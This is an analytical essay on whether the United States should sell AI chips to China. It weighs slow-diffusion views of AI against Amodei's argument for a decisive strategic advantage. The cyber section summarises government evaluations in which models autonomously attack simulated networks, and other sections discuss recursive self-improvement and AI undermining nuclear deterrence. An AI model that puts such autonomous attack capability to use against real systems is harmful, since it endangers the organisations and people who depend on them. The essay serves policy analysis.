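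The comparison with memory also gives only limited support to free sale. When Huang brought up DRAM, Patel pointed out that the United States restricts the technology for making the most advanced kinds. Huang said that "we sell a lot of DRAM and CPUs into China", and that he thought this was right. Both were correct, because Washington doesn't treat all memory alike. China can buy ordinary memory, but UnHerd (2025) reported that in August 2025 China was pressing Washington to ease controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into accelerators. Selling AI chips as we sell memory could therefore mean selling them freely or restricting them, depending on the kind of memory.

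### "AI as Normal Technology"

The claim that AI will take a long time to change the world draws heavily on "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. By "normal" they meant that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They warned that the word "is not to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they add that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, though they doubted it would get the point across.

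*AI as Normal Technology* divides the progress of a technology into three stages: invention, innovation (finding an application) and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal of scholarly reviews, a developer that builds a better language model has made an invention, and a company that turns the model into a legal research tool has made an innovation. Diffusion happens as law firms adopt the tool, which involves retraining staff, changing how they check work and deciding who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan's slides of the same title, for a World Bank conference, split diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, when people reorganise what they do around the tool.

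Benchmarks measure the first stage, and Narayanan warns that they don't show whether products are useful. A model can go from failing a law exam to passing it in a few months, while a law firm takes years to change. So he and Kapoor expect slow economic effects even if models improve quickly.

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, thinks that much of the evidence fits the view that AI is an ordinary technology. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed especially vulnerable. Thompson wrote that he could understand a plan to treat AI as normal and let Nvidia export powerful chips to China.

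In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan call chip export controls "a modest intervention" and say that reasonable people can disagree about where to draw the line. But they doubt that controls can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, because open-weight models follow the best models within months. They would rather focus on making hospitals, power grids and other likely targets harder to attack.

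They also limit their argument to the economy, where organisations have to change before a new capability produces economic gains. People who use the argument sometimes forget this limit. An attacker, they write, "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A small team with a capable model and enough chips can start looking for flaws in other people's software the day it gets them. Whether this makes AI dangerous depends on how well defenders can use the same tools, not on how quickly businesses such as law firms buy software.

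The Substack writer oliviahelens raises a different objection in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. She accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This seems logically right, because the effects could start slowly and still become very unusual, especially if AI begins to do the work of adapting organisations to AI.

### Jeffrey Ding's diffusion thesis

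Supporters of free sale get most of their historical evidence from Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who also co-wrote the formula for strategic assets. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that technological revolutions raise some countries above others more because those countries spread general-purpose technologies widely than because they dominate a few new, fast-growing industries and keep the profits. The second explanation is the usual one. General-purpose technologies keep improving, have uses in many industries and work well in combination with other inventions.

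| Period | Who pulled ahead | The usual focus | What Ding emphasises |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | Britain | Textiles and steam engines | Mechanisation across many trades |
| Second Industrial Revolution | United States | Chemicals, where Germany excelled | Machine tools and interchangeable parts |
| Late 20th century | United States | Consumer electronics and semiconductors, where Japan excelled | Computers across the whole economy |

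The Japanese case resembles the present most closely. In the 1980s American officials feared that Japan's strength in electronics and semiconductors would make it the leading economic power (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). Japan did dominate several of these industries, but American companies used computers more widely, and the United States had the productivity boom of the 1990s.

Ding attributes such differences to skills. A country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology to a bakery or a bank, and a few brilliant inventors can't replace them. Industrial Britain trained such engineers in evening classes at mechanics' institutes, and American universities later did so by creating computer science degrees. He thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, and that American officials worry too much about inventions leaking to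 China.

Four of the five reviewers in Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, praise the book but find gaps. Daniel Drezner objects that Ding can recognise a general-purpose technology only after the fact, which is little help to a government that has to choose now. Ding replies that researchers can spot likely candidates early, for instance by counting how many fields have patents that mention a technology. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen make a similar complaint about institutions, since Ding doesn't specify in advance which kinds of training will work.

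David Kang offers a simpler explanation, that Japan never caught up because it had far fewer people. China has four times the population of the United States, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a large population also consumes resources. He adds that Japan's economy reached 71% of America's at its peak, while China's is now at about 65%. Kang's point still weakens the comparison between Japan and China, because a country with China's population has less need to use technology better than the United States in order to match its power.

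Wei and Solingen observe that Ding concentrates on what happens inside countries, which is the most important criticism for chip exports. They ask whether dependence on foreign platforms could hold a country back, and why a leading power would let its technology spread to a rival. The outcomes in Ding's cases depend on schools, engineers and firms, so the cases are of little help in judging what happens when a rival has the engineers but another government withholds the machines.

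Machine tools are central to his account of America's rise, yet he and Allan Dafoe thought Washington was wrong to treat them as strategic in 1986. This is awkward for supporters of denial because it implies that a technology can help make a country a great power and still be a poor candidate for government control.

### Adoption in 2026

American firms are adopting AI steadily. The share using it rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, based on an unchanged question in the Census Bureau's survey. The figures come from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. The share will reach half of all firms in nearly five years if it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, or in about three and a half if it follows the S-shaped curve common for new technologies.

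Firms have adopted AI more slowly than the models have improved, but faster than factories adopted electricity. After the first power stations opened, American factories took about four decades to get half of their mechanical power from electric motors. This comparison makes AI adoption look faster than it is, because a firm counts as a user if a few employees use AI, whereas a factory had to rebuild its production line. But the survey also gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank, so it may understate how much of the economy AI has reached.

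McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, also from August, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks), up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this gap between application and diffusion.

AI may still be adding to the economy. The 37% who report an effect may be seeing a larger one than last year. Competition can also pass the benefit to customers through lower prices, which makes the country richer without raising any company's profits. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and the productivity boom came a few years later.

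These figures mainly describe American or international business. An American exporter would also want to know how fast Chinese firms are adopting AI and whether a chip shortage is slowing them down, which Census Bureau data do not show.

### Ordinary uses and national power

Much of a country's power comes from economic growth, but people who reject the idea of an AI race often treat growth as the alternative to a race. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), call the race a misnomer. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School, contrasts the arms-race view with AI's potential as a broad driver of growth. People who cite Ding to show that AI is not strategic leave out part of his argument. In an interview published as *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he calls economic power "the most fungible and transferable currency".

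A technology can add to a country's military power through economic growth even if no single sale of it looks strategic. When a bakery replaced its steam engine with an electric motor, for example, the change had no military importance on its own. But suppose that two countries have equally large economies that would both normally grow by 2% a year, and one of them spreads a new technology so well that it grows by 3% for 20 years. Its economy ends up about 22% larger than the other's (1.03²⁰ ÷ 1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.22). If both spend the same share of output on their armed forces, its military budget is larger by the same proportion, even if no soldier has ever used the technology.

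How much a chip sale helps the buyer adopt AI across its economy depends on what is holding the buyer back. If China mainly lacks engineers and well-organised firms, as Ding's theory suggests, more chips will add little and selling them is fairly harmless. If it mainly lacks compute, as some leaders of Chinese AI companies have said, according to Patel, more chips will speed up adoption. Ding's thesis then becomes an argument against selling even modest chips, because widespread use of AI requires a lot of inference, which a chip like the H20 does well.

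That argument could also justify restricting tractors and machine tools, since they make a rival richer too. A country that refused to sell anything useful would return to the total embargoes of the world wars. But the argument does show that a technology can be both ordinary and strategic.

Slow diffusion is a better argument against urgency. In the example above, if a chip shortage delayed the faster-growing country by a year, its output would be about 1% lower than otherwise, and it would catch up once the technology had spread everywhere. Nobody would expect that loss to decide a contest between great powers. Patel's case for denial relied on "these next few years" being critical, and people who think so are usually thinking of cyberattacks or superintelligence rather than ordinary business.

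Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) argues that the strictest controls made sense only if superintelligence was near, and that AI progress had since levelled off. Later results make the second claim hard to defend. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models have to work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the best score on the ARC Prize Foundation's standard set-up rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, though better scores on puzzles don't prove that superintelligence is coming.

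Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, note that Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which a government racing towards human-level AI would be unlikely to do. This is some evidence that China is not in such a race, although a government that was racing might still discourage the purchases if it cared more about protecting Huawei.

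Even if the slow view is right, a government can't just wait and see. Drezner points out that in Ding's theory the shift in power begins decades before it becomes visible, so by the time AI appears clearly in the productivity statistics, it may be late to respond. The slow view does change which responses make sense. Training engineers brings benefits over decades, but an embargo tends to work best early, before the other side has had time to build its own factories. A contest that lasts 20 years gives China plenty of time to build them.

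## The case that advanced AI is decisive

Supporters of restricting sales expect a much shorter contest. They think AI may soon do most skilled mental work better than people, and that the first state to control such AI could overpower its rivals before they caught up. If they are right, it hardly matters how long banks and law firms take to adopt it.

### Useful, large and decisive advantages

The usual name for this idea, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He meant a lead in technology and other resources that would let its holder take complete control of the world. A dispute about chips requires only a slightly weaker version, a lead that would let one state prevail over its rivals whatever they do.

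A country has a decisive advantage when its rival can neither protect what matters most to it nor inflict more damage than victory is worth. A large advantage changes how most conflicts between the two would end, but it leaves the rival those options. Most advantages that people call decisive fall well short of this standard. Better satellite photographs, for example, are useful to an army, but its opponent can hide its tanks or buy more of them.

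The American monopoly on nuclear weapons gave the United States a large advantage, but not a decisive one. It lasted from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. During those four years, the Soviet Union brought much of Eastern Europe under communist rule and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had few bombs at first and little wish to start another war, so it could not use its monopoly to control its rival.

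An advantage that is large but not decisive can still be a good reason to refuse a sale, though a government then has to weigh it against the revenue and influence it would lose.

### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, has made the best-known case for denying advanced AI to a rival. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is about "powerful AI", by which he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can work for days or weeks without help. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it could be one or two years away, or considerably further.

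His argument against selling chips to China has four steps:

1. If one country's armed forces controlled powerful AI and no other country had anything comparable, the others could not defend themselves. He likens it to a war between humans and mice.
2. Countermeasures, such as rival drones or stronger cybersecurity, would themselves require AI of similar power.
3. Each generation of AI can help to design the next, so the leader may become very hard to catch.
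4. Chips and the machines that make them are the main bottleneck. China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and powerful AI will probably arrive within those years.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei says that powerful AI would probably matter more than anything else to a country's military and economic strength, and that a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

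Each of the four steps could fail. If each had a 70% chance of holding, and they were independent, the whole argument would have about a 24% chance. Amodei doesn't claim certainty, and governments take precautions against much less likely disasters. The harder problem is that the estimates for the first three steps rest mostly on reasoning about AI that doesn't exist yet.

Amodei also argues that even if several powers had equally strong AI, an autocratic government could use it to watch and control its own people so thoroughly that they could never remove it from power. This is a reason to keep AI from such governments, but a weaker reason to refuse China one more shipment of chips, because China already runs AI surveillance with the chips it has.

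Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and a critique from Fudan University in Shanghai raises the question of what commercial interests and political considerations lie behind the June essay. The question is fair, though a Chinese university is hardly neutral either. Anthropic has also given up some business over this issue. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are in China or other restricted countries.

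American officials had made a more modest version of the case before Amodei's essays. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. He could want that without believing the lead would be decisive. The first controls followed three weeks later. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who had worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, told a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap. He was working for Anthropic by then, so his testimony adds little independent support.

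### Cyber operations

Every large program contains mistakes, and some let an outsider read data or run commands without permission. An attacker has to find such a flaw, write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of it), and work through the network from one machine to the next. Few people can do all of this well. If a model can, its owner can run as many copies of it as the available chips allow.

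The best public measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model starts with access to the network and instructions to attack it, and it may process up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

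In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, and averaged 22 completed steps. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports the later results, including those on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, built around industrial control systems.

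| Model | The Last Ones, finished | Cooling Tower, finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | none |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models with confidence. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. But the results show that a model can carry out the whole attack without human help, which none had done before April.

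Because an attack requires a long chain of steps, a small gain in reliability at each step can also greatly increase the overall success rate. If every step were equally hard, a model would need about a 96% chance of success at each one to complete the attack 30% of the time, and about a 98% chance to complete it 60% of the time.

AISI's simulated networks have no staff watching for intruders, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. If defenders had a 5% chance of stopping the attack at each step, the 60% success rate would fall to about 12% by the same arithmetic. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and a military command network should be much better defended than the small companies in these tests.

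Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked Anthropic's claims against about 15 sets of cyber tests. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), it estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Most of those tests measure how well a model exploits flaws, and Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessors at finding them.

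An attacker who could switch off a rival's electricity and telephones at the start of a war would have a large advantage, but not necessarily a decisive one. Cyber weapons become less useful after they are used, because the victim can study the attack and repair the flaw it exploited. The victim's armed forces may still be able to fight in the meantime. To be decisive, the attack would have to disable those forces too, including their nuclear weapons, and no public test comes close to measuring the ability to do that.

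### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI can do the work of AI researchers, a better model can help build an even better one. This is the most likely way for a large advantage to become decisive, because the leader's progress could accelerate.

Much depends on how strongly improvements in AI speed up further AI research. Suppose a 10% improvement speeds up research enough to produce a further 5%, which produces another 2.5%, and so on. The improvements add up to 20% and then stop, unless people keep adding new ones. But if the first 10% produced a further 11%, each round would be larger than the last, and the process would sustain itself.

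Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

The company collected these figures about itself and used its own models to judge how much of the work Claude was leading. Eight times as much code also does not mean that research is eight times as fast. If writing code took half of a researcher's time and AI made that half eight times faster, the whole job would go only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. Some of the extra code may also be less useful than what engineers wrote when each line took more effort.

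Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. This is compatible with Anthropic's figures, since AI can make researchers much more productive without starting a self-sustaining loop. Anthropic itself says only that full self-improvement could happen, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports doubts about even that.

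Writers from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, separate two claims in Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*: that AI companies are close to fully automating their research, and that doing so would be dangerous. The argument for denying AI to a rival depends on a third claim, that the leading country could keep the results to itself. If spies could steal the model or rivals could train their own models on its answers, faster progress by the leader would speed up its rivals too.

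Automated research would make chips matter more. China has many excellent AI researchers, about half of the world's by Huang's estimate, and today they help make up for its shortage of chips. If models did the research, a country could add researchers by adding chips, and a large pool of human talent would matter less.

### Military planning and intelligence

An intelligence agency can intercept far more messages than its analysts can read, and a commander can send out more drones than human pilots can fly. AI could remove both limits. Amodei imagines a powerful model directing swarms of millions of armed drones, and a "virtual Bismarck" advising on strategy.

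China's armed forces have bought models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. According to the same article, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models.

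Both governments clearly think the technology is worth having. But these reports cover purchases, staffing and restrictions, and don't measure how much better either side now fights or gathers intelligence. There is much less public evidence here than for cyber operations.

The virtual Bismarck is the least convincing part of the case. A model can practise writing code millions of times and check whether each program works, but wars and diplomatic crises are rare and every one is different. A strategist often fails because he doesn't know what the other government intends, and better reasoning can only partly make up for missing information. Drone swarms are more plausible, but they require factories as well as software. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones, so an American lead in software might only offset a Chinese lead in production.

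### Economic growth

Amodei thinks that powerful AI could raise economic growth to between 10% and 20% a year. If one country grew by 15% a year while its rival grew by 2%, and the rival got the same technology three years later, the first country's economy would by then have grown 43% relative to the rival's (1.15³ ÷ 1.02³ ≈ 1.43). It would keep that relative gain for as long as both countries grew at the same rate after that.

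This effect is far larger than the 1% loss from a year's delay under ordinary growth, but it is hard to call decisive. China's economy is already only about 65% the size of America's, according to a figure Jeffrey Ding cites, and China can still resist American pressure on most things it cares about. Growth would become decisive only if the gap lasted long enough for the leader to build much stronger armed forces.

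There is little sign of such growth so far. Amodei himself wrote in January 2026 that productivity gains from AI did not yet account for much of American growth. Spending on data centres contributed more, but it reflects what investors expect AI to do later.

### What a lead of months can buy

The value of a lead depends on how much progress the leader makes during it. If a follower takes the same path three months later, it stays three months behind however fast both go. But when progress speeds up, the leader is further ahead after those three months.

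In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. The table shows how much longer the leader's tasks would be than the follower's at that pace, a slower one and a much faster one.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | 2.8 times |
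| 12 months | 2 times | 5.9 times | 64 times |
| 24 months | 4 times | 34 times | 4,096 times |

Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A lead that long would be large at the middle pace, and could be far larger if AI research became self-sustaining. The estimate is rough because AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did far better than the trend. A model that can complete tasks 34 times as long also doesn't make its owner 34 times as powerful.

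The restricted release of Mythos Preview is an example of a short lead being used. Anthropic first gave the model only to selected companies and software maintainers, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic says that, with the model's help, Firefox fixed more security flaws in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May.

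Some of this increase came from money and attention. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use of its models, and Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one new flaw, which was minor.

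Still, a lead used in this way has lasting value. Once users have installed a repair, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw against them, even after rivals have built equally good models. The benefit is smaller when users are slow to update, because attackers can study a repair to learn what was wrong. A repair to Firefox also protects users in China as much as those in the United States. Much of the benefit was therefore shared, and the United States gained little over China.

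A government's spies could instead use the same months to exploit the flaws that a new model finds, without disclosing them. Patel feared this would happen if a Chinese developer built such a model first, and the reported work at the National Security Agency suggests that China has the same reason to fear an American lead.

Amodei also argues that a lead could make AI development safer. If China were well behind, American companies could use some of that lead to test their models more carefully. In an interview with Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk, he said that when two countries are nearly level, it makes sense for both to keep pushing, whatever the risk. This is a good argument for a lead, but it improves safety only if companies use part of the lead for testing, and every month they use that way leaves them a month less to gain a military advantage.

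### Chips, uranium and nuclear weapons

*Anthropic CEO* (Harvey, 2026) reports that Amodei compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea twice in January, in an essay and at Davos. In the essay's analogy, the seller then boasts that Boeing made the missile casings.

When Patel put this to Huang in April, Huang called the comparison "lunacy". Patel then tried a milder comparison to enriched uranium, which also has good and bad uses. Huang answered that a chip isn't uranium and that the Chinese can make chips themselves. Patel pointed out that the United States has more nuclear weapons than almost any other country and still doesn't want to send enriched uranium abroad. He said a chip was not a nuclear weapon, but it "enables a weapon of a kind".

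The physics of a simple atomic bomb has been public for decades, but most countries would struggle to build one because the material is hard to get. Many of the ideas behind AI models are also public, while the best chips are scarce. In both cases, a government that wants to slow a rival does better to control the scarce input than the knowledge.

Chips have far more civilian uses than enriched uranium, and no one can tell which chips are dangerous by inspecting them. Inspectors can distinguish the uranium used in most power stations, which is enriched to between 3% and 5%, from the roughly 90% enriched uranium that bomb designers want, but they have nothing comparable to measure in an accelerator. So a promise of peaceful use is harder to check, and a refusal to sell hurts many more harmless customers.

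Uranium also has a critical quantity, below which a country can't build a bomb, so keeping a rival even slightly under that amount is enough to prevent one. Chips have no such threshold, as Patel conceded. A sale of a thousand chips is therefore very unlikely to be decisive by itself, and a ban that lets some chips through can still do some good.

A country with a few dozen nuclear weapons can deter one with thousands, because even a few would do unbearable damage. But Patel argued that a million automated hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand. If he is right, being somewhat behind in AI may be worse than being somewhat behind in warheads.

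Huang is partly right about production. Huawei already makes accelerators in China, though they are not as good as Nvidia's. But about a dozen countries can enrich uranium, while a single company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the world's best AI chips. By that measure, chips are easier to control than enriched uranium, at least until China can make enough good ones.

Nuclear trade is also less restricted than the comparison suggests. The United States allows exports of low-enriched fuel for foreign power stations, under agreements that limit its use and provide for inspection. Treating chips like uranium would mean selling the weaker grades under strict conditions, which is closer to managed sale than to a ban.

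Huang also thought that American and Chinese researchers should talk to each other and agree on what not to use AI for. That doesn't conflict with export controls. The United States negotiated arms treaties with the Soviet Union for decades while CoCom restricted what its members could sell there. He worried too that talk of nuclear bombs would frighten Americans away from AI. That may be true, but it doesn't make the comparison inaccurate.

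When he writes about regulating today's models, Amodei compares them to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and says they may later resemble nuclear materials. This comparison is awkward for his argument that sales to China should be restricted, since American companies sell all three there. He could reply that a chip bought now will still work in several years, when it may run a far more dangerous model.

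### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Probably the best objection to the idea that AI could be decisive between great powers is that a state facing conquest can threaten to use its nuclear weapons. China and the United States both have enough of them to make the threat serious.

Amodei isn't sure that nuclear deterrence would hold. Powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or disable the satellites that detect a launch. It might let a government dominate another country through surveillance and propaganda, so slowly that there is never an obvious moment to threaten a nuclear response. Or an attacker might use drones and bet that nobody would start a nuclear war over them.

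The first of these possibilities requires almost complete success. Suppose that a country has ten submarines at sea and that AI gives its enemy an independent 95% chance of destroying each one before it can fire. At least one submarine would still have a 40% chance of surviving, with enough warheads to destroy several cities. A sane government wouldn't accept that risk. A breakthrough in detection might greatly improve the attacker's odds by exposing all the submarines at once. But the attacker would have to trust an untested weapon completely, and the defender could respond with quieter submarines or better protection for its communications.

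Gradual domination and limited attacks are harder to deter, since nuclear threats have never stopped espionage, propaganda or small wars. But both leave the victim time to respond. Surveillance and propaganda powerful enough to take over a rival great power would need AI far more capable than anything developers have shown so far.

Even a false belief that deterrence was failing could be dangerous. Amodei notes that governments might behave less predictably in a crisis if they disagreed about whether it still worked. If China concluded that an American lead in AI was weakening its deterrent, it might build more warheads or keep them ready to fire at shorter notice. Supporters of denial should count this response among the policy's risks, because it becomes more likely the better the policy works.

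### Slow armies and short leads

Armed forces buy equipment slowly, train people for years and change their habits reluctantly, but Anthropic argues that a regime with a new AI capability could field it "in weeks, not years". That seems right for software that runs on equipment an army already has, such as a hacking tool or drone guidance software, but wrong for a capability that requires new aircraft, factories or tactics. Anthropic offers no example of a whole army changing that fast. A one-year lead in AI could therefore matter a great deal in a cyber conflict but hardly at all in a naval war.

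The remaining objection is that leads in AI don't last. Mythos Preview appeared in April, and by May GPT-5.5 had matched the first version's success rate on The Last Ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's explanation that cyber skill increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and in working independently. Any developer that keeps improving its models should therefore reach the same level before long.

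OpenAI, however, can buy the best American chips, so it is a poor guide to what China can do. Supporters of denial say the chips matter because a Chinese developer without them would take much longer to follow. In May 2026, Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more and thought tighter controls could lengthen it. It also warned against calling the competition a race, because there is no finish line at which one side wins for good. That warning is hard to reconcile with the idea of a decisive advantage, and it suggests that Anthropic's case for controls depends less on a final victory than some of Amodei's language implies.

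Amodei doesn't expect withholding chips from China to work for more than a few years, because after that China will make its own. He would refuse to sell even if powerful AI were much further away, since he thinks China will build its own chip industry whether or not it can buy from Nvidia. But if powerful AI arrives only after China has enough chips of its own, the earlier refusals will have had little effect on who controls that AI.

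## How much AI capability extra chips would give China

Amodei's argument for refusing to sell chips assumes that China would use them to build better AI or build it sooner. How much China would gain depends on the chips its developers already have and how well they can manage without more.

### From chips to capability

AI developers use compute for experiments as well as for training and inference. They train many small models to find out which ideas work before they commit to one long training run. The later part of training takes additional compute, because the model attempts thousands of problems and software rewards the attempts that succeed.

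The size of a training run is easy to calculate:

operations = chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds

A developer running 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 35% of their rated 8-bit speed would perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. With 20,000 chips, the developer could finish in about half the time, or complete a run twice as large in the same 90 days.

Doubling the compute doesn't make a model twice as good, though. The Institute for Progress estimates that American developers have about 16 times as much compute for training as Chinese ones, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports the institute's analysis that this advantage should give American developers a lead of about 13 months if Chinese developers couldn't also learn from American models' answers. Sixteen times the compute is four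 doublings, so each doubling would add a little over three months. This generalizes from a single comparison, but it shows why a developer's first 10,000 chips matter much more than its tenth 10,000.

For inference, by contrast, a company that already has a good model can run about twice as many copies of it on twice as many chips. A sale of chips can therefore improve China's best model very little but greatly increase how much China can use it.

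### Whether China already has enough

Huang told Patel in April that China already had more than enough compute for the dangers Patel described. He said China had empty data centres with the power connected, so its companies could make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many. He added that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, and that developers had trained most of today's models on the Hopper generation, which he thought Chinese chips roughly matched.

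Patel answered that "any marginal compute is helpful", with or without a threshold. Both can be right, because Huang's claim is about whether China can do something at all, while Patel was mostly worried about when and how much. A developer needs some minimum of compute to build a given model within a reasonable time, and China as a whole probably has that much for most models that exist today. But each additional chip still affects how soon China can build those models and how widely it can use them.

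Evidence could help where Huang and Patel really disagree. If Huang is right, Chinese developers should have chips to spare, so they wouldn't pay a premium for smuggled ones, and losing a supplier wouldn't delay their next models. If Patel is right, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen some months after a cut in supply and narrow after a large sale. November 2026 offers a test, since Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments in the same week that Washington restricted renting chips abroad, but the results will be harder to interpret because Huawei is also making more chips.

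### How the chips compare

The table's figures for Nvidia's chips are the manufacturer's specifications. The Huawei figures come from Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), with the 910C's TPP inferred from the production estimates there.

| Chip | TPP | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 141 | 4.8 |
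| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | about 54,000 | 288 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 140,000 | 288 | 22 |

Patel told Huang that the 910C had between a third and a half of the H200's performance. That is too low on paper, since the 910C has about 80% of the H200's TPP and two thirds of its bandwidth. But Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so developers are likely to get less out of a 910C than they would expect from these figures.

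The newer Ascend 950DT has a lower TPP than the 910C. Huawei built each 910C from two large pieces of silicon, and TSMC in Taiwan reportedly made many of those pieces. For the 950 series, Huawei depends much more on SMIC and shrank each piece by about 40%. Epoch AI thinks it did so because manufacturing defects spoil a larger share of large pieces than of small ones. So the 910C's TPP partly reflects foreign manufacturing that Huawei can no longer rely on.

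The B300 and Rubin get their highest scores with 4-bit numbers, so a developer who trains with 8-bit numbers gains much less by moving from an H200 to a B300 than the table implies. In inference, the gain is larger than the table implies. Epoch AI has an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent with a long history to keep in memory. On that index, a GB300, a close relative of the B300, has eight times the capacity of an H200, and the next generation has about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, as the Russian site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). These figures are calculated, and when Epoch AI checked the GB300 with a Chinese model, Kimi K3, it got only about half the predicted output. Still, selling the H200 and withholding Blackwell probably holds back more inference than a comparison of TPP would imply.

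### What clustering weak chips recovers

Huang's idea of combining more weak chips works fairly well. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips. Multiplying the figures in the table gives the Huawei system about 4.8 million TPP, compared with 3.9 million for 72 B300s. It also has more than twice the memory and twice the total memory bandwidth.

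This suits mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many parts. Operators can spread the parts over hundreds of chips, so no single chip has to hold or calculate much.

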